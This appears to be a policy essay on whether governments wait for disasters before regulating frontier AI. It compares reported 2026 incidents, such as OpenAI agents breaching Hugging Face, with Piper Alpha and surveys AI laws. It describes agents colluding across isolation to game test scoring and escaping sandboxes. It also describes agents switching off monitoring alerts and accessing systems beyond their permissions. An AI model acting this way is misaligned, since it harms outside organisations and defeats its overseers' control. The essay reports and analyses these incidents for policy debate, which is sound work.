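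The research organisation METR examined the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to the resulting *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and were looking for another way to get a passing score. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scoring worked.

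The damage was modest. The agents obtained credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. The company later said that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* reports that Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told a conference in Helsinki that the agents had stolen no critical data.

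OpenAI had several warnings beforehand:

- By 26 May agents in a training run had got onto the internet without permission, and one of OpenAI's internal teams noticed.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in a security test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 4 July the agents' activity brought down a shared internal service. Responders found the next day that somebody had gained administrator-level control of it.

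OpenAI took the service offline, closed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents escaped through a different weakness the next day.

Nypro's managers had likewise restarted the Flixborough plant within days, without learning why the reactor had cracked. OpenAI was more careful, since it identified and fixed particular faults. But the people in charge of its response had not yet realised that the agents were communicating with one another, so they did not understand the main danger of the system they were repairing. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, it could have acted sooner on some of the early signs.

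OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot". In debates about AI, the phrase means an incident that reveals a danger but is limited enough to leave time to act on it.

### Other breaches

Other organisations besides Hugging Face were affected. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests that it had set up wrongly, some as far back as April. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that a harmful software package from one of the models ran on 15 computer systems. Meta and Google have also disclosed breaches of real organisations.

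In June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The public did not learn of it until September. California later cited access to non-public data on Australian government websites in a lawsuit against OpenAI, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

The same lawsuit suggests that the public knows about only a minority of these incidents. California says OpenAI told state investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 cases when the state sued in November. No court has tested the state's account. Not all of the cases were successful attacks, and some may have been minor, but outsiders cannot judge how serious the unpublished ones were.

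METR's own list covers several developers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. This gives some support to OpenAI's claim, in reply to the lawsuit, that California was singling it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has found.

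### Are these focusing events?

The table compares the incidents with Piper Alpha on four parts of Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event. It also includes the deaths that lawsuits have linked to chatbots.

| | Sudden? | Visible harm? | Concentrated in one place or group? | Did the public and officials learn of it together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piper Alpha, July 1988 | Yes | 167 deaths and a burning platform | Yes, one platform | Yes, almost at once |
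| Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | Yes to outsiders, though OpenAI had earlier warnings | Little, and nobody hurt | Yes, mainly one company | Nearly, within days |
| Medicare files, June 2026 | Yes | Little | Yes, one public body | No, the public learned in September |
| Deaths linked to chatbots | No | Yes, but one case at a time | No | No, often through lawsuits |

The Hugging Face attack probably qualifies, as the Windscale fire did, because it pointed to possible future harm. It seemed new even to people in the industry. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the attack had felt "very weird and unprecedented", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

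The Hugging Face attack was weak as a focusing event because there was so little to see. Anyone watching the news in July 1988 could understand that the Piper Alpha platform was on fire and men were dying. The attack consisted of messages between computers, and people needed an expert to explain why it mattered. Experts could also disagree about whether it showed a coming catastrophe or a badly run test. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, took the second view when he announced the lawsuit. He dismissed "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI and blamed a company culture that put growth ahead of safety.

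AI incidents may also become too common to attract attention. A focusing event has to be unusual, and if agents escape from tests dozens of times a year, journalists will stop reporting most of the escapes even if the danger is growing. None of the incidents at signal SN109 became national news before the Ladbroke Grove crash.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, connected it with the attack the next day and told the public on 21 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* adds that Hugging Face had already reported the break-in to law enforcement. The public learned the main facts almost as soon as the companies did, largely because Hugging Face had detected the attack and announced it first.

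The Medicare case shows how easily an AI incident can fail to create public pressure. If OpenAI knew about the access for part of the three months before September, it had time to investigate and prepare an explanation before any Australian politician could ask about it. If it did not know, nobody outside the company could have reacted either. Either way, there was no public pressure in June, whereas Nypro could not have hidden the Flixborough explosion even for a few hours.

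### Who investigated, and with what powers

A British public inquiry into a major accident can usually require witnesses to give evidence, and it recommends changes to the law. The investigations of the 2026 incidents divided these jobs among several bodies:

| Investigation | Could it compel evidence? | Could it recommend or make law? |
|---|---|---|
| Cullen's inquiry into Piper Alpha | Yes | Yes, and ministers had promised to carry out its safety recommendations |
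| OpenAI's internal investigation | It controlled its own records and staff | It could suggest laws, but with no official standing |
| METR and Redwood Research | No | No official role |
| Australian parliamentary hearing | Yes, but with little reach outside Australia | Yes |
| US Senate investigation | Yes, if the committee issues subpoenas | Yes, and senators vote on laws |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Yes | It can advise Congress and make some rules |
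| California's attorney general | Yes | He can support bills, but the lawsuit applies existing law |

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, just over six weeks after the attack. The report is unusually frank for a company document. In it, OpenAI describes the warnings in May and June and admits that staff let a test continue after an alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the report that the company had missed or failed to act on several of the warnings. But OpenAI chose what to include, and outsiders could not question its managers about their decisions.

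METR's report came out the same day. Two METR staff and one Redwood researcher worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. METR had planned on two days, but OpenAI invited the team back twice after the researchers raised questions and pointed to missing data. The researchers received about 1,300 full records of agents' work and had to rely heavily on AI to read them because the records were so long. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000.

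OpenAI also chose which dates the investigators would cover and could remove non-public information from their report, although METR says that any removal that mattered to the conclusions is noted in the report. The investigators did not examine OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs, and did not check the claims in OpenAI's report.

This left out what had mattered most to Lord Cullen after Piper Alpha, which was how the company and its regulator had managed safety. METR explained in detail what the agents did, but it had no authority to find out why the staff on call let the June test continue, or what their managers had told them to do in such a case.

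METR also acknowledges that it depends on good relations with AI companies, and that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They took this into account when agreeing on the wording, but they stand by their conclusions. A judge with legal powers has less reason to worry about being invited back. METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with enough access to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

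The closest British parallel to METR's investigation may be the Penney inquiry into the Windscale fire, which was also brief. METR was more independent, since Penney sat on the board of the organisation he was investigating. But Penney reported to a public body overseen by ministers, while METR worked at the invitation of a private company.

The American authorities had stronger powers. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI over the attack. The FTC, which enforces consumer protection law, was also looking into several AI companies, as an official confirmed to Reuters in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). But Axios reported that the FTC inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so the inquiry is poor evidence that the attack moved the federal government to act.

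California went furthest, suing OpenAI on 16 November. Bonta had announced a formal investigation in August and served the company with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). His office said that OpenAI had still not answered its "detailed questions" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it had engaged constructively with him and would keep doing so.

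The lawsuit claims that OpenAI misled the public about its safety and that its testing was a public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers a community or a considerable number of people. The state wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and hand over any profits from the alleged wrongdoing. It also wants a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for a company of OpenAI's size. A different way of counting could produce a much larger penalty, but an order to change practices would probably matter more.

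A lawsuit can make hidden documents public, but its purpose is to decide whether a defendant broke the law. It may take years or end in a settlement, and it can delay other investigations, as the prosecution after the Southall rail crash did. OpenAI's lawyers may advise its staff to say less about their mistakes while the case continues.

### Pauses in training and a shelved release

The companies stopped some of their work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models the company planned to release. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and the training system rewards success. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks and halted security tests by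 outside groups.

OpenAI's first pause did not solve the problem. On 20 September, about three weeks after the large run restarted, an agent in training escaped its isolated environment and contacted an outside chatbot. California's complaint says OpenAI detected the escape within minutes, but the run went on for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in, according to IBTimes UK. Detection was much quicker than in July, but the system still failed to stop the run automatically.

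OpenAI then announced a broader pause of other training, testing and use of its most capable models with software tools, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, which had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

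These steps were costly, and no law specifically required them. They are evidence that a serious incident can change a company's behaviour without killing anyone. But OpenAI set no end date for the September pause, and it would decide for itself when its safeguards were good enough to restart. OpenAI was relying on better monitoring to make its models safe. In early October, however, it reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

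### Deaths linked to chatbots

Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face without injuring anybody. Most of the deaths that families and prosecutors have blamed on AI followed private conversations between a chatbot and one person.

In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself after months of conversation with a companion chatbot, designed to act as a friend or partner. His mother sued the chatbot's maker. In 2025 another family sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT had guided their teenage son to suicide. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, discussed that case with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and said he was encouraged by the company's response, according to Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025).

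State governments later sued OpenAI too. Florida was first, in June 2026, claiming that OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks (Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). By November at least eight states were suing. They allege that the chatbot has given dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to harm themselves or others. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them.

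Lawmakers responded with rules specifically for AI companions. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. California passed a similar law in October 2025, with extra protections for children and a right for injured users to sue. Neither law requires a company to get a regulator's approval before releasing a chatbot.

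California's legislature also passed a stricter bill, which would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless they could show that the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of certain harms. The bill described letting children use inadequately protected chatbots as a "reckless social experiment" (quoted by the law firm Kelley Drye, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed the narrower law but vetoed this bill the same day, because he thought it could amount to a ban on children using such products.

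The narrow law came about 20 months after the Florida boy's death, while the offshore safety case regulations came more than four years after Piper Alpha. The narrow law was also much easier to write, because legislators could require companies to add warnings and crisis procedures without setting up a body of experts to judge whether each product was safe.

### Why scattered harm has a different effect

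Scattered deaths can outnumber those in a famous disaster without anybody noticing a pattern. About 49,000 people die by suicide in the United States each year. If chatbots contributed to one in 200 of those deaths, a figure chosen only for illustration, that would be about 245 people a year, more than died on Piper Alpha. But they would account for only about five of the more than 900 suicides each week, spread across the country, and coroners would not see the connection unless they routinely asked about chatbots.

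The cause of death is also harder to agree on. Nobody doubted that the men on Piper Alpha died because of the fire. When a person who was already depressed dies after talking to a chatbot, a court has to consider their illness, their family and what else was happening in their life, as well as what the chatbot wrote. The company can dispute each case separately, and the answer in one may do little to settle the next.

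The remedies people ask for also differ. A bereaved parent may want age checks, or an alert when a child mentions suicide. These measures could save lives, but they would not stop an agent from breaking out of a test environment before a product reaches the public. Deaths linked to chatbots can therefore lead to many AI laws without bringing a government closer to licensing the most capable models.

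Public interest in a single explosion fades, but scattered harm continues, which helps reformers. New chatbot cases keep reaching the courts and give legislators repeated reasons to return to the subject. One person's story can also represent many others. British workers had been dying from asbestos for decades when, in 1979, an advisory committee recommended licensing for some asbestos work. In July 1982 a television documentary followed Alice Jefferson, 47, who was dying of a cancer caused by asbestos she had worked with for a few months as a teenager. Millions of people saw it, and ministers made the licensing regulations the following year.

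## Frontier AI law made without a catastrophe

The European Union, California and New York had all passed laws on frontier AI before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. No AI disaster had prompted these laws, which mostly require developers to explain how they manage the dangers of their models. None makes a company wait for a regulator to accept that explanation before it trains or releases a model. Britain, with decades of experience of safety cases, still had no frontier AI law in December 2026.

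### The European Union's rules for general-purpose models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft regulated AI systems by their use, with stricter rules for uses such as hiring and policing, and had no separate rules for models that can do many different jobs. EU governments had started to discuss such models before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but the chatbot's success made them a central issue in the negotiations. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy pushed for codes of conduct instead of binding rules for these models, partly to protect their own AI companies. The negotiators agreed on binding rules that December, and the Act became law in 2024.

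The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which roughly means those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that any model that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train has systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet this threshold. The developer must also test the model, "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

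A code of practice from July 2025 gives developers one way to comply. A company that signs it writes a framework for managing the risks and sends the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time of release. The AI Office can challenge the report, but the company can release the model without the office's acceptance, much as a chemical site could start work under CIMAH.

The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a company to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model", and fine it for refusing. The Commission can therefore stop a dangerous model, but it has to find the danger first, whereas a new oil platform cannot operate until HSE has accepted its safety case.

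### California, New York and Illinois

California's first attempt was SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed after technology companies lobbied hard against it. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write safety protocols, keep the ability to shut a model down and arrange annual audits, and it would have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Newsom objected that it covered the largest models regardless of how people used them, but he agreed with its author that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action".

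Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani and Singer, 2025) set out the group's recommendations, which informed a second law, SB 53. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

SB 53 applies most fully to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have revenue above $500 million a year. These companies must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. They must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. They must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

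The words "comply with" make the framework legally enforceable. California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, much as the British authorities can prosecute an oil company that departs from its safety case. But unlike a railway company under the 1994 regulations, an AI developer can rewrite its framework without permission if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

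An earlier draft of SB 53 included annual audits from 2030, but legislators took them out. Two other bills from the same 2025–26 session dealt with who should check developers' claims. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but developers that obtained it would have had some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 would have set up a state register of AI auditors, with rules on their conduct, but would not have required anyone to hire an auditor.

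New York also weakened its RAISE Act before it became law. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The developer would have judged the risk itself, but a court could have disagreed later. After technology companies lobbied against the bill, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law, and they dropped the prohibition. From January 2027, large developers must publish and follow a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours. They must also register with the state, which is a form of notification.

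Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028, a check that California and New York left out. An audit is stricter than a report because somebody examines whether the developer does what it claims. It is less strict than acceptance because the developer can train or release a model without first getting a good result.

Expert warnings and earlier bills did more than any accident to bring about the state laws. Supporters of the California and New York laws worried that AI could help someone make a biological weapon or could escape human control, neither of which had happened. Illinois could build on both laws. Lobbying affected how strict the laws were more than whether they passed, since California and New York both dropped a ban on unreasonably dangerous releases but kept the duty to publish a framework.

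### Whether any law requires acceptance

The table shows the strictest control that each law places on a frontier model.

| Law | Strictest grade of control | Acceptance needed before release? | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Report to the regulator, which can later seek a recall | No | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Published report | No | January 2026 |
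| New York RAISE Act | Published report and registration | No | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audit | No | Audits from 2028 |
| China's generative AI rules | Security assessment and filing | In practice yes, for many public services | August 2023 |

China comes closest to requiring a regulator's acceptance. Its internet regulator published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release, and the final rules took effect that August. A company must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm before offering the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. The process is officially a filing, but in practice companies have waited for the regulator's approval before launching.

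This is close to a licensing regime, and China created it without an AI disaster. But its main purpose is to control what chatbots tell the public, especially about politics. It does not apply to a model that a company trains and uses only for its own research, so it would not have covered the OpenAI research prototype that took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

As far as was publicly known in early December 2026, no country required a company to get a regulator's acceptance before training a frontier model, and neither the EU nor any American state required it before release.

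Even without a licensing law, the American government has stopped a model. On 12 June 2026 it issued an export control directive that effectively suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide, according to *Check Before Launch*, a paper from the American think tank Third Way. Another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and told officials. Third Way objects that the government had not systematically assessed whether Fable 5 was more dangerous than other models. The order could halt one product quickly, but it gave other developers no guidance on what they would need to prove.

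### The White House accord

US federal rules for frontier developers have been easy to undo. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies training the largest models to report their plans and safety test results to the federal government. The order was legally binding but did not require approval of the results. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

After the incidents of summer 2026, Trump chose a voluntary agreement. He had posted in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. NDTV Profit reported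 that Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

The accord calls for an external auditor, which California does not require. But a company that ignores the accord risks only bad publicity and the president's displeasure. Under SB 53, a company can be fined for ignoring its own framework. The accord shows that serious incidents can lead to a quick political response without leading to a law.

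### Britain's promise of binding rules

Britain also responded to ChatGPT without a disaster to prompt it, but it issued guidance instead of passing a law. In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a policy white paper that asked existing regulators to apply five broad principles, including safety and fairness. It proposed no new AI regulator and no immediate legislation. That autumn Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, and hosted an international summit on AI safety. The institute became the AI Security Institute in 2025.

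Sunak gave two reasons for holding back on AI legislation. He wanted to encourage innovation, and he asked how Britain could write "laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand". In February 2024 his government accepted that every country would eventually have to legislate on AI, but only "once understanding of risk has matured".

Labour was more definite in its manifesto for the 2024 election, which promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Hansen quotes this promise in *Burnham, neoliberalism and AI* and argues that the party soon abandoned it. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its plans for legislation, the new government said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation".

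The government first planned a narrow bill that would have made companies submit models like the one behind ChatGPT to the institute for testing, according to Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare*. Compulsory testing would have gone further than California's law, though companies would not necessarily have had to pass the tests. The government postponed the bill to stay in line with the Trump administration and avoid discouraging investment. In June 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, was planning a broader bill, also covering copyright, for the next parliamentary session.

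Public opinion does not explain the delay. Mediafax cites a survey by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes in which 88 per cent of Britons wanted the government to be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a serious risk.

The broader bill did not appear either. In spring 2026, Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* complained that there had been no bill or consultation in the 20 months since Labour's first King's Speech, and called the government's approach "wait and see". The government still said that frontier AI needed new legislation.

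### Calls for a bill in 2026

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face attack. In August his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government would consider regulation if its voluntary arrangements no longer protected the public (IBTimes UK, *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow If Tech Giants Fail Voluntary Safety*). Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked him in a letter of 4 September whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the attack (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Three days later, the government published an update on its AI policy that listed no frontier AI bill.

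The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to ban artificial superintelligence. The bill defines this as AI that could seriously damage Britain's security because it can override or sideline human authorities, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the ban, but the government said it was not the right approach. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support. Sobel's bill also differed from a safety case law, because no company could have gained permission by showing that its system was safe.

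On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which Sobel chairs, called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. The committee's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) deals mainly with discrimination, privacy and remedies for people harmed by AI, but it also covers prior approval for high-risk activities. The proposed regulator could test systems before they reached the market and withdraw risky ones, according to *AI & Human Rights* (Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor, 2026). Computer Weekly reported from the inquiry that existing bodies such as Ofcom, the communications regulator, cannot refuse a new AI product or approve it in advance. Baroness Chakrabarti, a committee member, said that no developed country would do without a medicines regulator.

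Narayan promised more in a speech on 12 October, saying "We will legislate wherever necessary," according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*. The government planned to amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament, to deal with serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society, noted that the plans placed no obligation on AI developers. Even the duty to report incidents might fall only on the victims, such as operators of essential services.

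In November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the most detailed proposal so far. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to examine a model, require safety evidence before release or halt deployment. The committee wanted an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from the AI Security Institute. The regulator would be able to pause dangerous training and delay or prohibit a release, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

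These powers would be stronger than any in the American state laws. Whether they amounted to licensing would depend on whether a developer could release its model if the regulator did nothing. If it could, the system would resemble the American drug law of 1938 more than the offshore safety case.

Two days after that report, the government replied to the human rights committee. It did not commit to an AI bill, a statutory oversight body or a legal footing for the AI Security Institute, according to Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*.

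### The attack on the benefits system

On Friday 27 November, attackers hit the computer systems of the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits to millions of people. Burnham told MPs the following Monday that the speed and nature of the attack showed it had been "enabled using AI tools", according to the Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). Officials had taken services offline, which stopped people making new claims or updating existing ones, but regular payments continued. There was no evidence at that point that anyone had taken personal data.

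Burnham also read from a letter he had just received from the AI Security Institute. Its staff were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. He said the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

Burnham's response was mainly international. Britain would use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at a summit in November 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out the compact's aims, including human control of AI, rapid reporting of incidents and independent checks on developers. He also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. Asked about an AI bill, he indicated that agreement on international principles should come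 first and gave no timetable for legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

### Whether Britain was waiting for a disaster

None of these ministers said that Britain should wait for a disaster before legislating, but some of their conditions come close to requiring one in practice. Narayan would consider regulation if voluntary testing stopped protecting the public, and the Conservatives wanted the risks to be better understood. A disaster would clearly meet Narayan's condition, but a minister could dispute almost any lesser evidence.

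Their other reasons fit the timing better. In 2023 governments had little experience of the technology, so not knowing what to require was a serious obstacle. It was a weaker excuse by late 2026, when ministers could study European and Californian law and the business committee's list of gaps.

Economic growth and relations with Washington explain more of Britain's lack of binding AI law. Labour had a narrow bill in mind but delayed it because of American policy and the possible effect on investment. The law firm Lewis Silkin also blamed a "Washington effect" for the absence of a binding law (Davé, 2026, *AI Report Card Update!*). This reason remained after the prime minister changed. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported that the Trump administration had temporarily blocked testing bodies outside the United States from examining new American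 models. The AI Security Institute had resumed that testing by October 2026 but still depended on voluntary cooperation. Ministers may have worried that a strict British law would put its access at risk, though they did not say so.

The events of 2026 are also rough evidence that the lack of a serious incident was not the main obstacle to a frontier AI bill. After the Hugging Face attack, Narayan offered only amendments to a cyber security bill, and the November reply to the human rights committee promised nothing further. The attack on the benefits system had more effect on the prime minister. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the journalist Tom Ough, who thought it had taken that attack and the institute's letter to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI. But Burnham still put an international agreement ahead of a British law.

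Neither attack is known to have killed anyone, so this test cannot rule out that a larger disaster would have a larger effect. But it suggests that a disaster would have to both draw the government's attention to the problem and overcome its economic and diplomatic reasons for delay. Warnings from the industry may help. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reports that Burnham told MPs some people at the leading AI companies had said intervention was needed. Industry support also helped after Piper Alpha, but ministers then had a specific British proposal to carry out.

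Burnham acknowledged that governments might have to introduce safeguards before the Manchester summit. If Britain waits for the summit before it legislates, more than three years will have passed since Labour first announced its plans in the King's Speech.

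## Whether to license frontier AI before a disaster

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a law that would make American AI companies get federal approval for their most advanced systems. By October Anthropic was circulating its own draft bill, which would let a company go ahead unless the government persuaded a judge that a model was about to cause a catastrophe. The choice between these approaches depends partly on whether it is too dangerous for governments to wait for a disaster before requiring approval.

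### Approval in advance or a court order later

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would combine licensing with a ban on AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Companies would have to pause other advanced work until a new federal department had rules and a way of reviewing models. They would then need approval before deploying an advanced system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The department would also license the companies' laboratories, according to The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison*.

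Anthropic confirmed on 16 October that it was sharing its draft AI bill, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the bill would require the largest developers to test their models, publish safety plans and let outside evaluators review them. The government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable risk that it would soon cause over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or damage above $1 billion. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Only the Department of Commerce could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge to block the model. The law would override some state AI laws.

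The casualty threshold is not especially high, since the Clapham crash killed 35 people and seriously injured 69. Showing that the risk is foreseeable would be harder. Nobody involved in designing the Flixborough plant had foreseen an instantaneous disaster, so in May 1974 an official would have had little evidence to show a judge. The danger at signal SN109 would have been easier to show, because eight drivers had already passed it at red. Unlike a court order, which can deal with a danger somebody has already found, a safety case requires the operator to look for dangers.

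### The case for legislating first

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook, wants governments to act now. In February 2026 he said that letting companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" was "a total dereliction of duty", according to *AI ‘arms race’ risks human extinction, warns top computing expert* in The Straits Times. He believes the heads of the main AI companies want to stop racing, but investors would fire any who stopped alone. A law that applied to every company would remove that problem.

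Russell also says that one chief executive, whom he won't name, expects no government action before a "Chernobyl-scale disaster". In *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Gardels quotes Russell as saying the executive considers this the best case, because the alternative is a much bigger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe later. This is a second-hand account of one person's opinion, but it fits the common view that only a disaster will move governments. In *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, Gilman reports that Russell's examples of such a disaster include an engineered pathogen and a cyberattack that shuts down a national power grid.

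The main argument for legislating first is that the first AI catastrophe may be too large to learn from. The amount of cyclohexane at the Flixborough works limited the size of the explosion there. Afterwards Britain still had a government, courts and engineers who could examine the wreckage, and the rest of the chemical industry kept running. The harm from a pathogen that spreads between people isn't limited by the amount first released, and the same might be true of an AI system that copies itself from one computer to another.

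Another, less extreme argument is that legislation takes time. Seven years and five months passed between the Piper Alpha fire and the date when it became illegal to operate any platform without an accepted safety case. Counting back the same period from December 2026 gives July 2019, when OpenAI's best language model was GPT-2, which could write a few plausible paragraphs before its text became incoherent. An AI law that took as long would come into force when the models that prompted it were long out of date. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a book about Google DeepMind, also says in *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (Higgins, 2026) that the sooner regulation comes, the better.

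Nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is or how much licensing would reduce the risk, which makes the benefit of licensing hard to estimate. Gilman cites Russell's figure of $16 trillion for the cost of the COVID-19 pandemic. If licensing cut the yearly chance of an AI disaster on that scale by one in a thousand, it would save an average of $16 billion a year. If it cut the chance by one in a million, it would save $16 million a year, less than the £35 million a year that HSE planned to spend on its offshore division in the mid-1990s.

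The "reasonably practicable" test favours safety when the risk and the burden of reducing it are close, but it still needs a rough estimate of the risk. Russell starts from the worst outcome. In *‘AI was trained to imitate humans. It has learnt the survival instinct’*, he asked Sinha what chance of failure people would tolerate if failure meant human extinction: "One in a million, one in a trillion?" The question is fair if extinction is a real possibility, but many opponents of licensing doubt that it is.

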